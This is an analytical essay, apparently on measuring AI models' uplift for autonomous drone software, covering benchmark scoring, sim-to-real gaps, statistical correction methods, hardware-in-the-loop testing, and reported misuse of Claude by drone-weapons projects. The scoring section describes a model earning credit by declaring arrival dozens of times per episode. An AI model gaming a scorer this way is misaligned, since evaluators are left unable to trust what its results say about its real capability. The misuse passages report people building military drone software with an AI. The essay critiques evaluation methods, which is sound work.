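In the simplest task, flying to a still and visible target, Qwen3.5-9B came within 5 metres in 18 of 20 episodes (90%), more often than any other model. But only seven episodes (35%) counted as successes under the scoring rule, which placed it joint third, because in the others it declared arrival too early or not at all. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest rate of credited success, at 65%, and reached the target in 70% of episodes.

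The 35% figure is the better measure of autonomous capability, because a drone flying alone has to recognise that it has arrived or it may carry on past its destination. If a person is watching the camera image and can tell the drone to stop, the 90% figure may be closer to what the drone and the person could achieve together. That figure is an upper limit, since the person would not know exactly when the distance fell below 5 metres.

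The nine models together succeeded in 182 of 720 episodes (25%). In another 61, the drone came within 5 metres of its destination, but these counted as failures because the model never declared arrival. Including them would raise the success rate to 34%.

The rule also favors models that declare arrival often. A false declaration carries no penalty and the flight continues, so a model could declare arrival at every opportunity and eventually be right. In a revised version of the study, Qwen3.5-27B declared arrival about 39 times per episode and earned credit in 97% of the episodes in which it reached the target. Qwen3.5-9B averaged one declaration every two episodes and earned credit in 34% of such episodes. The researchers connect such differences with how well models follow standing instructions. That may be right, but part of the difference between these two models could be that one declared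 arrival about 80 times as often.

The revised version also shows how much scores can depend on the test setup. GPT-5's average across the four tasks rose from 29% to 55%, and Claude Opus 5's from 26% to 46%. Both trailed Qwen3.5-27B in the first version but beat it in the second. These gains are too large to be due to chance. At least some episodes had changed, since a flight to a cyclist began 16 metres away in the first version and 20 metres in the second, but it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

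Results varied even with identical settings. The researchers flew the first version's 80 episodes three times with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which succeeded in an average of 43.7 per run, with a standard deviation of 7.8. If episodes were independent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 4.5. Three runs are too few to prove that something else was varying, but computer load is a plausible cause. The researchers had noticed that success fell when a busy computer slowed the control loop, especially when the target was moving, and they repeated the affected runs under controlled conditions.

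A slow simulator clock can have the opposite effect, because it may hide differences in speed that matter in real flight. The revised version added 28 episodes in Isaac Sim, where one simulated second took about 11 real seconds. If a model spent four real seconds on a decision, a moving target travelled for only about 0.4 simulated seconds. Claude Opus 5, one of the slower models, rose from fourth place in AirSim to second. A small model that the researchers had trained for the task led in their real flights because it answered quickly, but it succeeded in only 18% of the Isaac Sim episodes. The overall rankings in the two simulators were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so simulation can separate strong models from weak ones fairly well.

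### When a simulation score is a floor

Anthropic accepts that nothing substitutes for hardware tests when software must work reliably in the field, and that it did not measure uplift directly. It still describes its results as "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models had no internet access, no library of complete solutions and no person studying the flight data, all of which a motivated person would provide. Anthropic also judges that a human partner could have helped fix most of the mistakes that held back the weaker models. Its wider concern is also based on real misuse found by its threat team.

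The argument is plausible as long as the drone stays in the simulator. Someone who finds a working program online, or notices that a sensor reading has the wrong sign, can save the model several launches. In DroneCATS, a person who recognised when the drone had arrived could turn some of Qwen3.5-9B's 11 uncredited approaches into successes. Human help can also do harm, for example if a beginner overrules a model that was right, but a person who lets the model work would do no worse than the model alone.

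Human help and other resources can raise a model's score, while moving from simulation to real flight can lower it. The score a model gets alone in simulation is therefore a floor for real flight with help only if the gain is at least as large as the loss. Anthropic gives good reasons to expect a gain, but a simulation-only test can't measure the loss.

The size of A matters too. Suppose real flight lowers the score by 30 points, an invented figure. Opus 5 scored 80% with the parked vehicle, so help could add at most 20 points. The real score could then not exceed 70%, and 80% would not be a floor. With the moving vehicle, Opus 5 scored 47%. If help added 40 points there, the real score would be 57%, and 47% would be a floor. A score of 0% is always a floor, though not a very useful one. The argument is therefore least secure for high scores, which people are most likely to quote.

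Several features of the vehicle test could make L large. Its graphics are far simpler than reality, so the software that interprets the images does not need to be as robust. Each flight also began with the drone in the air and the vehicle in view, and Anthropic marked the vehicle with a box in the first image, so the model never had to find it. In the first version of DroneCATS, the best success rate for a still target fell from 65% to 40% when the target started out of view, although that comparison involves different software and a different task. Anthropic also told the models roughly how the vehicle would move.

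Simulation also made development convenient. The models received the closest distance after every launch, and a crash only used up one of their 12 attempts. Opus 5's small physics model may have been especially helpful in simulation, because a few equations can probably imitate a simulator better than they can imitate real air.

But simulation made some parts of the task harder. Anthropic notes that camouflaging a vehicle or reducing its contrast is easier in simulation than in reality, and that real drones may have better cameras. The near-zero scores in the hardest settings could therefore understate real-world performance. The argument that simulation scores are a floor for real performance is quite convincing in those settings, but it establishes little because the scores are so close to zero.

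Even a reliable lower bound on capability would not be a lower bound on uplift, which also depends on how well people do without AI. Anthropic describes the expertise needed for this kind of code as historically scarce and expensive, which suggests that people without AI would do badly. Holder agrees that models can help non-experts, but he considers the field "not that hard" and says that the necessary knowledge fits in a few hundred lines of well-documented code. He thinks a sufficiently motivated person could have done the work in 2022. If he is right, AI access may mostly save such people time, while less persistent beginners could still gain a great deal. Neither he nor Anthropic gave the tasks to beginners without AI.

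## Measured differences between simulated and real flight

Anthropic didn't measure how much performance the same software would lose outside the simulator, so it is unclear whether its simulated scores are a floor for real flight. Other researchers have measured this loss for particular drones, mostly indoors and mostly with control software they had trained themselves. Their results show which parts of a flight the simulators got wrong and by how much. For an uplift study, though, the size of the loss matters less than whether it is the same for people with and without AI.

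### Where the gap comes from

A drone's mass and inertia (how strongly it resists turning) are the simplest sources of error. Suppose the simulated drone weighs 1 kg, but the real one weighs 1.2 kg because it carries an added camera and wiring. If a program sends just enough thrust to hover in simulation, the real drone will accelerate downwards at about 1.6 metres per second squared. This error greatly affects a program that sets the thrust itself, but hardly affects one that only chooses waypoints for an autopilot that holds its own height, because the autopilot corrects the error almost at once.

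The position of the weight matters too. In *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024), Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues fixed a 200-gram weight to one end of a 985-gram drone and flew it in circles. The typical position error rose from about 5 to 40 centimetres with a controller tuned for the unloaded drone, and from about 6 to 17 centimetres with one that adapts during the flight. The weight and its position were the same in both cases, so the size of the error depended on the software as well as the drone.

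Commands take time to reach a drone's motors, and the motors take time to change speed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, measured a communication delay of about 90 milliseconds when a computer on the ground steered the drone by radio, and under 30 milliseconds when the computer was on board. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 45 centimetres in 90 milliseconds and 15 centimetres in 30. They found the delay by commanding the same sudden rotation in reality and in simulation, then delaying the simulated commands until the two responses matched. They warn that a drone may oscillate rapidly or lose control in real flight if its software was trained without this delay.

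Airflow is harder to measure in advance. When Zhang and colleagues flew their drones in wind of up to 3.5 metres per second, the tuned controller's typical error rose from about 2 to 18 centimetres on a 267-gram drone, but only from 5 to 7 centimetres on a 985-gram one. A simulation without wind would therefore overstate the accuracy of software for the small drone much more than for the large one. These figures come from only three flights per condition.

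Simulators may leave out the noise and limits of real sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose accelerometers regularly reached the top of their range in hard turns. Its camera sat on a flexible mount, so the viewing angle changed after crashes and repairs. Camera images seem to cause more trouble than position data. Sun and colleagues found that software given the drone's position and speed directly could fly real drones after training without simulated sensor noise. For tasks that relied on vision, they had to add noise to the simulated depth images.

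*Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (Molchanov, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how much motor lag and noise matter by leaving each out of the training simulator, then using the trained neural networks to fly a tiny real drone in a figure of eight. The mean position error in real flight was 19 centimetres when the simulator included both, 21 without motor lag and 24 without noise. Each figure comes from one network that the researchers picked out of five, so a difference of 2 centimetres could easily be due to chance. Neither omission was disastrous at the moderate speeds of this test.

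### Fifty simulated and fifty real passes through a gap

*Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (Arza, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between simulated and real flight for one manoeuvre. The drone is 31 centimetres wide and has two side arms that fold when they touch something, so it can squeeze through an opening narrower than itself. The team recorded 50 simulated and 50 real passes through a 20-centimetre opening. For each pass, they noted the greatest tilt and rotation speed in the first 0.2 seconds after the crossing, when the drone is recovering from the contact.

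The median tilt was 42% lower in simulation than in real flight, and the median rotation speed was 15% lower. Arza and colleagues attribute this mainly to three differences: the finished drone was 20% heavier than the simulated one, its inertia differed by 10 to 18% depending on the axis of rotation, and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. In a similar set of straight passes, the drone's median peak rotation speed was 10.5 radians per second, which is fast enough to turn it about 8 degrees during that delay.

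The researchers then repeated the 50 simulated passes with the real drone's mass and inertia, and with a motor response fitted to its flight logs. The error in tilt fell from 42% to 4% and the error in rotation speed from 15% to 6%. They changed all three together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. These three differences explain most of the gap, but correcting them required the finished drone and its flight logs, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the real passes this well beforehand.

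The drone made its passes indoors and got its position from external cameras, so weather and errors in its own vision did not contribute to the gap. Arza and colleagues had also adjusted the controller for real flight, for example by raising the motors' minimum speed from 83 to 200 revolutions per second. Some of the original difference may therefore have come from the software settings.

Whether a 42% error in tilt changes the failure rate depends on how the test defines failure. If the real median were 50 degrees, an invented figure, the simulated median would be 29 degrees. A test that failed every pass with a tilt above 40 degrees would then accept most simulated passes and reject most real ones. A test that required only that the drone get through and recover might show no difference. In the set of straight passes, the real drone succeeded 20 times out of 20.

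The real flights also included a kind of failure that was not on the simulation's list of crashes. When the drone approached at 30 degrees, the leading arm came out of its joint in 1 of 20 passes, and at 35 degrees in 3 of 20. The simulation would not have predicted this even with its mass or motor delay corrected.

### Replaying a real flight in the simulator

Comparing 50 simulated flights with 50 real ones shows how the averages differ, while replaying a recorded flight shows how simulation and reality differ from moment to moment. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) defines two measures of this kind, both tracking how quickly the drone rotates.

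To measure the actuation playback gap, the researchers started the simulated drone in the same state as the real one and gave it the motor commands from the flight log. The gap at time t is the absolute difference between the real and simulated rotation rates, summed over the three axes. Nothing corrects the simulated drone's drift, so small errors build up. Across 160 half-second segments of flight, the average gap was about 3 degrees per second after 3 milliseconds, and it kept growing. The researchers considered this good enough because their controller issued a new command every 1.4 milliseconds.

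For the set-point playback gap, the simulator instead receives the pilot's set-points, which are the rotation rates the controller is trying to reach. The same controller runs in the simulator and on the drone, and computes motor commands separately in each. Because it keeps correcting its errors, the simulated and real flights stay fairly close. The gap averaged 6.5 degrees per second, with spikes during aggressive manoeuvres.

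Actuation playback mainly tests the simulator's physics, so the result should not depend much on who wrote the flight software. Set-point playback tests the simulator and the software together. In an uplift study, participants with and without AI might use the same simulator and drone, and so have the same actuation gap, but their programs could have quite different set-point gaps.

Mysore and colleagues also show why it helps to replay identical requests. Their controllers had an average tracking error of 6.75 degrees per second in simulation and 4.20 in real flight. A random generator produced the simulated requests and a pilot produced the real ones, so the comparison mixes the sim-to-real gap with a difference in what the drone had to do.

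Correlation is another common measure, but it can be weak evidence that a simulator matches reality. In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues flew a drone around a circle with a radius of 1 metre at three speeds, in simulation and in reality. The simulated and real position errors had a correlation of 0.652 (p = 0.002), and the team concluded that their simulator captured real flight reasonably well.

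That conclusion may be right, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it. A simulator that always predicted half the true error would still have a correlation of 1. Pooling three speeds can also produce a correlation if faster circles are harder in both simulation and real flight, even when the simulator can't predict which flights at a given speed will go badly. A p-value of 0.002 at this correlation implies about 20 pairs of measurements, which seems to be more than the number of real flights. Some pairs probably came from the same flight, which would make the result less certain than the p-value suggests.

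A simulator can also rank software incorrectly. Molchanov and colleagues tested two controllers that both hovered within an average of 5 centimetres of their target in Gazebo. On the real drone, the averages were 9 and 21 centimetres. A third controller never took off in Gazebo but hovered in reality with an average error of 14 centimetres. An evaluator who relied on the simulator would have rated the first two equal and rejected the third.

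### Racing against human pilots

Despite these errors, software trained in a simulator can fly very well. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their drone Swift had beaten champion pilots on an indoor track. They trained Swift's neural network with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. However, they used an external motion-tracking system to train the part of Swift that corrected its position estimates. The races also took place in a controlled laboratory setting (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*).

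MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, then won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, on a course that other people had built. *Science Robotics* published the scientific account in October 2026. MonoRace flew two laps through 11 gates with one camera and no outside tracking. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, and it reached speeds of up to 100 kilometres per hour. It knocked out three human world champions, but none of them recorded a finishing time against it, and MonoRace did not record one in the final either. The fastest human time elsewhere in the knockout was 19.14 seconds.

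The MonoRace team trained the steering network entirely in simulation, randomly varying the drone's physical properties between training flights. Most properties varied by 40% or more, so the network could not rely on one exact mass or motor response. In the fastest real lap, the forces on the drone sometimes went beyond the 30% variation used in the team's simulated tests, but the drone still completed the lap.

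Bahnam and colleagues found that real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, but the simulator predicted reliability poorly. All the networks succeeded about 90% of the time in simulation, which didn't accurately reproduce the errors in camera-based position estimates that sometimes caused real crashes. Rigs that fly a real drone on simulated camera images can help separate errors in flight physics from errors in vision.

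The races show that good results in simulation can carry over to a demanding real course when experts prepare for the differences between simulated and real flight. They are not direct evidence about uplift, because no beginner used a language model to write the software. Specialists designed the training and used real flights to adjust the camera settings after crashes and repairs.

### How the gap biases simulated uplift

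An uplift study compares two groups, so it has two gaps. Let S be a group's success rate in simulation and R its success rate in real flight, with the subscript A for people with AI and C for the control group. If uplift is the difference between the groups, then

simulated uplift = S_A − S_C

real uplift = R_A − R_C

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

simulated uplift − real uplift = (S_A − R_A) − (S_C − R_C).

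The bias in simulated uplift is the AI group's drop in success rate from simulation to real flight minus the control group's drop. If both groups drop by 20 percentage points, the simulated uplift is correct even though both simulated success rates are too high. Simulation overstates uplift if the AI group drops more and understates it if the control group does.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be:

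| | Simulation | Real flight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI | 80% | 35% | 45 points |
| Control group | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Uplift | 40 points | 10 points | 30 points |

AI access still helps in real flight, but only a quarter as much as in simulation. A study that flew only the AI group's programs would find that group's 45-point gap between simulated and real flight, but calculating the bias in the simulation's estimate of AI uplift also requires the control group's gap.

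The ratio of the two groups' success rates stays the same only if both groups keep the same fraction of their simulated success. If each group in the example lost 20 points, the rates would fall from 80% and 40% to 60% and 20%. The difference would still be 40 points, but the ratio would rise from 2 to 3. An evaluator who says that the gap between simulation and real flight "cancels out" therefore needs to say whether uplift is being measured as a difference or a ratio.

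The bias is easier to predict when the control group does badly in simulation. If that group succeeds in 5% of simulated flights, its success rate can drop by at most 5 percentage points in real flight. Simulation therefore overstates uplift if the AI group's rate drops by more than 5 points. Many beginners without AI would probably do this badly on a hard flight task, and the overstatement could then be almost as large as the AI group's entire drop.

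Measuring real uplift directly takes many flights. If the true success rates were 35% and 25%, an evaluator would need about 325 independent flights per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 flights per group, the standard error of the difference would be about 14 points, which is larger than the 10-point uplift.

### Why AI-written code might lose more

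The gap could plausibly be larger in the AI group because a model can revise and retest its program far more often than a beginner could in the same time. Some of the changes that raise the simulated score fix real mistakes, but others may only suit the simulator, such as a setting that works because simulated motors respond instantly.

Mysore and colleagues found that controllers they trained for longer did better in simulation but often did worse on the real drone, so they stopped training early. Neuroflight, an earlier system from the same research group, had produced dozens of controllers that flew well in simulation, but only one proved controllable on the real drone. Molchanov and colleagues added motor lag to their simulator partly to stop their networks from exploiting physics that could not occur in reality.

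Picking the best of many versions can also inflate a score by chance. Suppose a model writes ten programs that each have a true simulated success rate of 50%, and tests each one in ten flights. The best of the ten will score about 74% on average. New simulated flights would reveal the inflation, and Anthropic's GPS test scored finished programs on five fresh flights. But fresh flights in the same simulator can't reveal that a program depends on the simulator's errors, because every new flight contains them too.

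The trained controllers had about a million or more automatic training steps, while a language model in Anthropic's vehicle test had 12 launches and could reason about its observations. It might add a safety margin for noisy sensors because its training data describes real drones. The control group could also tune its code to the simulator, and a beginner's code might fail in wind. MonoRace shows that heavy training in simulation can produce controllers that work in real flight if the simulated conditions vary enough. A larger gap between simulated and real flight for AI-written code is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, and flying programs from both groups would test it.

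### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real flights

An evaluator who can afford only a few real flights can use them to correct a large simulation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robots that handle objects. They run many simulated trials, choose some of the same situations at random, and repeat those with a real robot. Their estimate of real performance is

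simulated mean + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials.

Suppose a drone program succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated flights, and the evaluator repeats 20 of them in reality. The program succeeded in 18 of those 20 in simulation (90%) but succeeds in only 9 in reality (45%), a drop of 45 percentage points. Subtracting this drop from 80% gives an estimated real success rate of 35% across all 1,000 situations. The real flights alone would give an estimate of 45%, but the 20 situations were probably easier than usual, since the program did better on them in simulation than it did overall.

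The correction removes the simulator's average bias, whatever its size. It does not always make the estimate more precise, because the paired differences have random variation of their own. Let σ² be the variance of a single result, the same in simulation and reality, let n be the number of real flights, and let ρ be the correlation between paired results. With unlimited simulation,

variance using real flights alone = σ² / n

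variance of the corrected estimate = 2(1 − ρ)σ² / n.

The corrected estimate has the smaller variance only if 2(1 − ρ) is below 1, so ρ must exceed 0.5. If ρ is below 0.5, adding the simulation in this way makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it.

The evaluator can make the estimate more precise by giving the simulated results a weight, λ. The estimate then becomes λ times the simulated mean, plus the average of (real result − λ × simulated result). If the simulated and real results have equal variances, the best weight is their correlation, ρ, and the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − ρ²)σ² / n. The table shows how many real flights without simulation would give the same precision as one paired flight.

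| Correlation | Simple correction | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.652 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

At Zhang and colleagues' correlation of 0.652, 20 paired flights would give about as precise an estimate as 29 unpaired ones, or 35 with the best weight. These figures are only an illustration, because the correlation describes position errors across three speeds, not successes and failures in matched situations. The evaluator must also estimate the best weight from a few flights, which reduces the advantage.

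Pass-or-fail scores make the method weaker when the gap is large. The invented AI group succeeds 80% of the time in simulation and 35% in reality. Even if every program that succeeded in reality had also succeeded in simulation, the correlation could not exceed about 0.37, and 20 paired flights with the simple correction would be worth only about 18 ordinary ones. For the control group, which succeeds 40% of the time in simulation and 25% in reality, the correlation could reach 0.71, and 20 paired flights could be worth up to 29 ordinary ones. Measuring how close the drone stayed to the object instead might allow a higher correlation.

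In robotics, pairing real trials with simulated ones has so far produced useful but modest savings in real trials. Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials to get similarly precise results, so each paired trial was worth about 1.25 to 1.33 ordinary ones. They also give an example in which the gap between simulation and reality was too large for simulation to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator for delicate handling tasks, and reconstructs each real scene in three dimensions so that its simulated twin looks similar. Outdoor drone flights would be harder to pair because gusts of wind can't be reproduced on demand.

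An uplift study would have to make the correction separately for each group, because applying the AI group's correction to the control group would assume that simulated and real results differ by the same amount in both. The programs flown on real drones also need to be a random sample of each group's programs, including ones that failed in simulation. Astu and colleagues flew only missions that had passed every simulated check, so their three outdoor successes could not correct the simulated success rate. Random selection means flying some programs that will probably crash the drone, which is a good reason to start with a light drone and a net.

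## Hardware-in-the-loop rigs

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing lets an evaluator run untried programs on real equipment with much less risk of a crash. A bench rig uses real electronics and a simulated aircraft, whereas in a flying rig a real drone flies around an empty room and only its camera images are simulated. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "tested with hardware in the loop" unless they know which hardware was real.

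### Signals on the bench

A bench rig for a find-and-follow program might repeat this cycle:

1. The simulator calculates where the aircraft is and what its sensors would measure there.

2. It sends the motion and position readings over a cable to the real flight controller, and sends camera images to the small computer that the drone will carry for vision.

3. The program under test runs on that computer. It picks out the object and sends the flight controller a command, such as to move left at 1 metre per second.

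4. The flight controller works out the motor commands and returns them to the simulator, which moves the simulated aircraft.

In a SITL test, the simulator and the autopilot can wait for each other. In a hardware-in-the-loop rig, the boards run in real time, so a slow program delivers its output late. Suppose the camera supplies 30 images per second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each. A program might need 20 milliseconds for most images but 60 for one in every fifty. Its average of about 21 milliseconds is within the limit, but it misses the deadline about every 1.7 seconds. On a desktop five times as fast, the slowest image would take 12 milliseconds and the fault would never appear.

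*FlightBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the speed of seven navigation programs on a powerful desktop and on the small Nvidia computer that the drone carried. The times cover mapping the obstacles, planning a path and controlling the drone.

| Program | Desktop | Drone's computer | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 1.4 ms | 12.3 ms | 8.8 times |
| LMT | 2.8 ms | 13.2 ms | 4.8 times |
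| EGO-Planner | 3.5 ms | 24.9 ms | 7.2 times |
| NPE | 4.9 ms | 17.1 ms | 3.5 times |
| Agile | 5.6 ms | 27.5 ms | 4.9 times |
| Fast-Planner | 8.2 ms | 39.2 ms | 4.8 times |
| TGK-Planner | 12.0 ms | 37.6 ms | 3.1 times |

All seven planners could easily keep up with 30 images per second on the desktop. On the drone's computer, Fast-Planner and TGK-Planner would fall behind if they had to finish one image before starting the next. EGO-Planner was faster than NPE on the desktop but slower on the drone, mainly because its mapping time rose from 3 to 24 milliseconds. An evaluator therefore can't estimate onboard speed by multiplying every desktop time by the same number.

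Small delays can make a flight fail. In a separate simulated test, messages between programs arrived about 45 milliseconds late. LMT succeeded in 90% of runs when Yu and colleagues had trained it with random delays, and in 30% when they had not. For LPA, the rates were 50% and 0%. A simulation can reproduce such a delay only after someone has measured it on real equipment.

HIL rigs can also reveal faulty connections and firmware settings. For example, an autopilot might abandon the mission if it receives no command for half a second. A program that takes 0.1 seconds to load its vision software on a desktop, but 0.7 seconds on the drone's computer, would trigger this rule only on the drone's computer. Jiang and colleagues also recommend HIL for testing how a system recovers from hardware faults. A tester can unplug a cable during a simulated flight without breaking anything.

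A bench rig has no real airflow, and its simulated readings usually bypass the drivers for the board's own motion sensors, so a fault in those drivers can go unnoticed. The motors don't turn, so they don't shake the board or drain the battery. The simulated images include glare, blur or lens distortion only if the tester adds them.

### A real drone among virtual obstacles

A flying rig uses a motion-capture system, a set of cameras around the room that measures the drone's position and tilt. A computer draws the view from the same position and tilt in a virtual scene. The program receives this image and chooses a command, which the drone carries out in physical flight. The motion-capture cameras then measure the new position, and the cycle repeats. Sun and colleagues draw 30 images per second by default, so a drone flying at 5 metres per second moves about 17 centimetres between images.

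Because hitting a virtual pillar doesn't break anything, the rig can be used to test fast flight among obstacles in an empty room. But it can't reproduce the airflow around a solid pillar or what happens to the drone after a collision.

The table compares the faults that the two rigs can reveal.

| Source of the fault | Bench rig | Flying rig |
|---|---|---|
| Processor load | Yes, on the board under test | Only if the program runs on the drone |
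| Timing | Delays in the boards and cables | Also delays in the motors and any radio link |
| Drivers | Some, because simulated readings bypass real sensors | Most, except those for the camera |
| Firmware settings | Those that don't depend on real sensors or motors | Most |
| Motors, battery and vibration | No | Yes |
| Aerodynamics | No | Yes, in indoor air |
| Real light and lens effects | No | No |
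| Weather and outdoor radio conditions | No | No |

A flying rig can also remove a large part of a vision task. In *Learning Quadrotor Control From Visual Features Using Differentiable Simulation*, Heeg, Song and Scaramuzza (2024) threw a drone by hand and had a neural network stabilise it. The network used the positions of seven points on the ground as they would appear in a camera image. A computer calculated these positions from motion-capture data, so the team could test the control software without building a detector to find the points in real images.

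The drone recovered from every throw, but in one trial it came close to the floor first. Heeg and colleagues suggest that a better model of observation noise would help, because the motion-capture measurements contained errors that were absent from the network's training. The flying rig exposed this weakness even though the computer calculated the drone's camera data exactly from the measured position.

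A casual reader can miss this arrangement when a paper uses the words "vision-based" and "real-world". In *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal*, Gerdpratoom, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained software to fly a drone through a gap with 6 centimetres to spare on each side. In their real-world experiments, the software received black-and-white images, drawn by a computer during the flight, that showed only the shape of the gap. The drone really flew, but its software did not have to recognise a gap in an ordinary camera picture. A find-and-follow program tested this way could skip almost all of the "find" half of the task.

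### E2E-Fly from training to real flight

Sun and colleagues use a flying rig as the third of four stages in E2E-Fly, a system that takes a neural network from training to real flight. Specialists built both E2E-Fly and MonoRace, and neither tests uplift.

Training takes place in a fast simulator called VisFly. The six tasks are hovering, following a path, landing, racing through gates, landing by sight, and racing among obstacles. On the first four, training took an average of about 69 minutes with a common form of reinforcement learning and about 20 minutes with a method that uses the simulator's equations to work out how to improve the network. In the obstacle race, Sun and colleagues report a 100% success rate across three simulated tracks, with top speeds above 10 metres per second, but they don't state how many attempts this covers.

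Sun and colleagues then run the trained network in AirSim without changing it. This can expose a network that relies on VisFly's errors, because AirSim's are unlikely to be identical. They give no success rate for this stage, so it isn't clear how many networks would fail it.

They used the flying rig only for the race among obstacles, and again reported no success rate. In the final stage, they flew the networks on a real drone without retraining them and concluded that performance was nearly the same as in simulation. Their published curves support part of this conclusion, showing that the real and simulated aircraft responded to commands in very similar ways after the team had matched the simulator to the drone.

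However, similar responses don't establish similar success rates. E2E-Fly shows that networks can pass through all four stages, but not how often they do. It defined a successful landing as one within 10 centimetres of the target horizontally and 5 centimetres vertically, so counting successful landings at each stage would have shown how much performance the network lost on the way to real flight.

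The HIL and real flights also used different drones. In the HIL flights, a 470-gram drone received commands by radio from a computer on the ground, while in the real flights a 750-gram drone ran the network on its onboard computer. The HIL flights therefore tested real motors and real air, but only the real flights tested whether the network could run on the onboard computer. If the obstacle race had gone better on one drone than on the other, the difference could have come from the images, the aircraft or the computer.

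### Two programs in three scenes

FlightBench, an earlier paper, makes a stronger claim about HIL. Yu and colleagues write that trends in flight performance were "consistent and order-preserving" between simulation and reality. If that were generally true, an evaluator could rank programs in simulation and expect the ranking to hold in real flight.

The numerical evidence comes from two programs tested on a flying rig in three scenes. EGO-Planner calculates a path from a map of obstacles, while Agile uses a neural network. Agile flew less smoothly in all three scenes, with a score for jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) 8 to 12 times EGO-Planner's. In the five simulated scenes for which the paper gives detailed results, the ratio was about 4 to 27. Agile also had the higher acceleration score in every scene, simulated or real.

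Three scenes are a small sample. If the two programs were equally smooth and the scenes were independent, Agile would still be rougher in all three with probability 1 in 8. The large difference in jerk makes chance a much less likely explanation than the count alone would. It seems reasonable to accept that Agile is rougher than EGO-Planner both in simulation and on the rig.

But this is only one of the 28 possible pairs among FlightBench's eight programs, and the order of two very different programs is the easiest to preserve. Evaluators often want to compare models with close scores, and a small error in the simulator could reverse their ranking. Even within the simulation, the order depended on the measure. Agile's path was more sharply curved than EGO-Planner's in four of the five scenes and slightly less curved in the fifth.

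The most important omission is the success rate, which Yu and colleagues report for the simulated flights but not for those on the rig. In simulation, EGO-Planner succeeded more often in one scene, Agile in three, and they tied in one, so there was no consistent ranking for the rig to preserve. Smoothness matters for energy use and safety, but the HIL results don't show an evaluator which program reaches its destination.

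The rig flights also used scenes with different difficulty scores from the simulated ones, and the drone averaged 1.3 to 1.5 metres per second, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 in simulation. An evaluator therefore couldn't correct the simulated scores by pairing each real flight with a simulated one. Yu and colleagues also flew the two programs with real cameras among real obstacles, but the numerical comparison comes from the rig, where a computer supplied the images.

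### A project that reached development boards

Investigators of real cases can rarely choose which tier of evidence they get. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a military drone-software project that the company believes was run by a small freelance team in Russia. The team began the project in mid-May 2026 and used Claude to write and test its code. Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

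Anthropic reports that the team ran the software in a software-in-the-loop (SITL) setup, loaded firmware onto development boards (circuit boards for testing code), and prepared computers small enough for a drone to carry. Anthropic takes this as confirmation that the team was testing with hardware in the loop. It does not report a flight, a success rate, whether the software kept up with incoming data, or whether all its parts worked together. The team claimed to have Russian state funding, but Anthropic could not verify this.

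Loading firmware onto a board proves less than running it successfully, because a board can accept a program that then stalls or crashes. The absence of a reported flight doesn't prove that the team never flew, because Anthropic mainly sees what people do with its models, and the team could have flown a drone without telling Claude. Anthropic says that its view of another weapons programme in the same report was limited.

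The other programme, in Yemen, did reach a field test after using simulation. The test appears to have failed, and the people involved returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The failure could have come from the software, the hardware or the way they ran the test, so it does not measure the sim-to-real gap. But it shows why simulator or bench evidence should not substitute for a successful field trial.

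The drone case is also weak evidence of how much uplift Claude provided. Anthropic says that the people in its four weapons-development cases already had expertise in the relevant hardware and firmware. No comparable team worked without AI, so nobody knows whether this one would have reached the same point more slowly or not at all. In its chapter on cyberattacks, the company describes uplift as the extra harm done with AI, judged by speed, scale and depth. Investigators therefore have to estimate what the same people would have done without it.

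In Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that models from a year earlier would have been worse at improving drone software. This is plausible, and Holder's comparison of two Claude generations also suggests this. But comparing newer models with older ones doesn't measure uplift.

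### Code that runs on real electronics in real time

A bench rig can show that the code runs on real electronics in real time, which is a narrow but useful claim. The evaluator needs the same type of board that the drone will carry, with every part of the software running at once and sensor data arriving at the normal rate. The test should last as long as the mission, because a program may run well for one minute and fail after ten when the processor overheats or the memory fills up. Useful results include the share of images processed on time, the longest delay and the number of restarts.

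A flying rig can also show that the software controls a real aircraft in indoor air. It supports the claim about onboard electronics only if the software runs on the drone. Neither rig can show that the drone can do the whole find-and-follow task, because neither requires it to find a real object with a real camera.

In an uplift study, the evaluator would load programs from the AI group and the control group onto the same type of board. Participants with AI might choose larger vision models that work on a desktop but overload the drone's processor. Or the AI might warn them about the processor's limits, while the control group discovers the problem too late.

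Few published evaluations of AI models include hardware-in-the-loop testing, probably in part because it takes so long. Anthropic's vehicle test involved 540 launches for each of five models, or 2,700 in total. At one minute per launch, including the reset, a single bench rig would need 45 hours. That is feasible, but a simulator can run many copies at once, often faster than real time. A flying rig also needs charged batteries, a room with motion capture and someone to watch the drone.

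Physical equipment also complicates a test of autonomous capability. If a model loads faulty firmware and the board stops responding, a person may have to reset it, and the evaluators must then decide whether the reset counts as help. Other researchers can download a simulation, but to repeat a bench test they need the same board, connections and firmware version.

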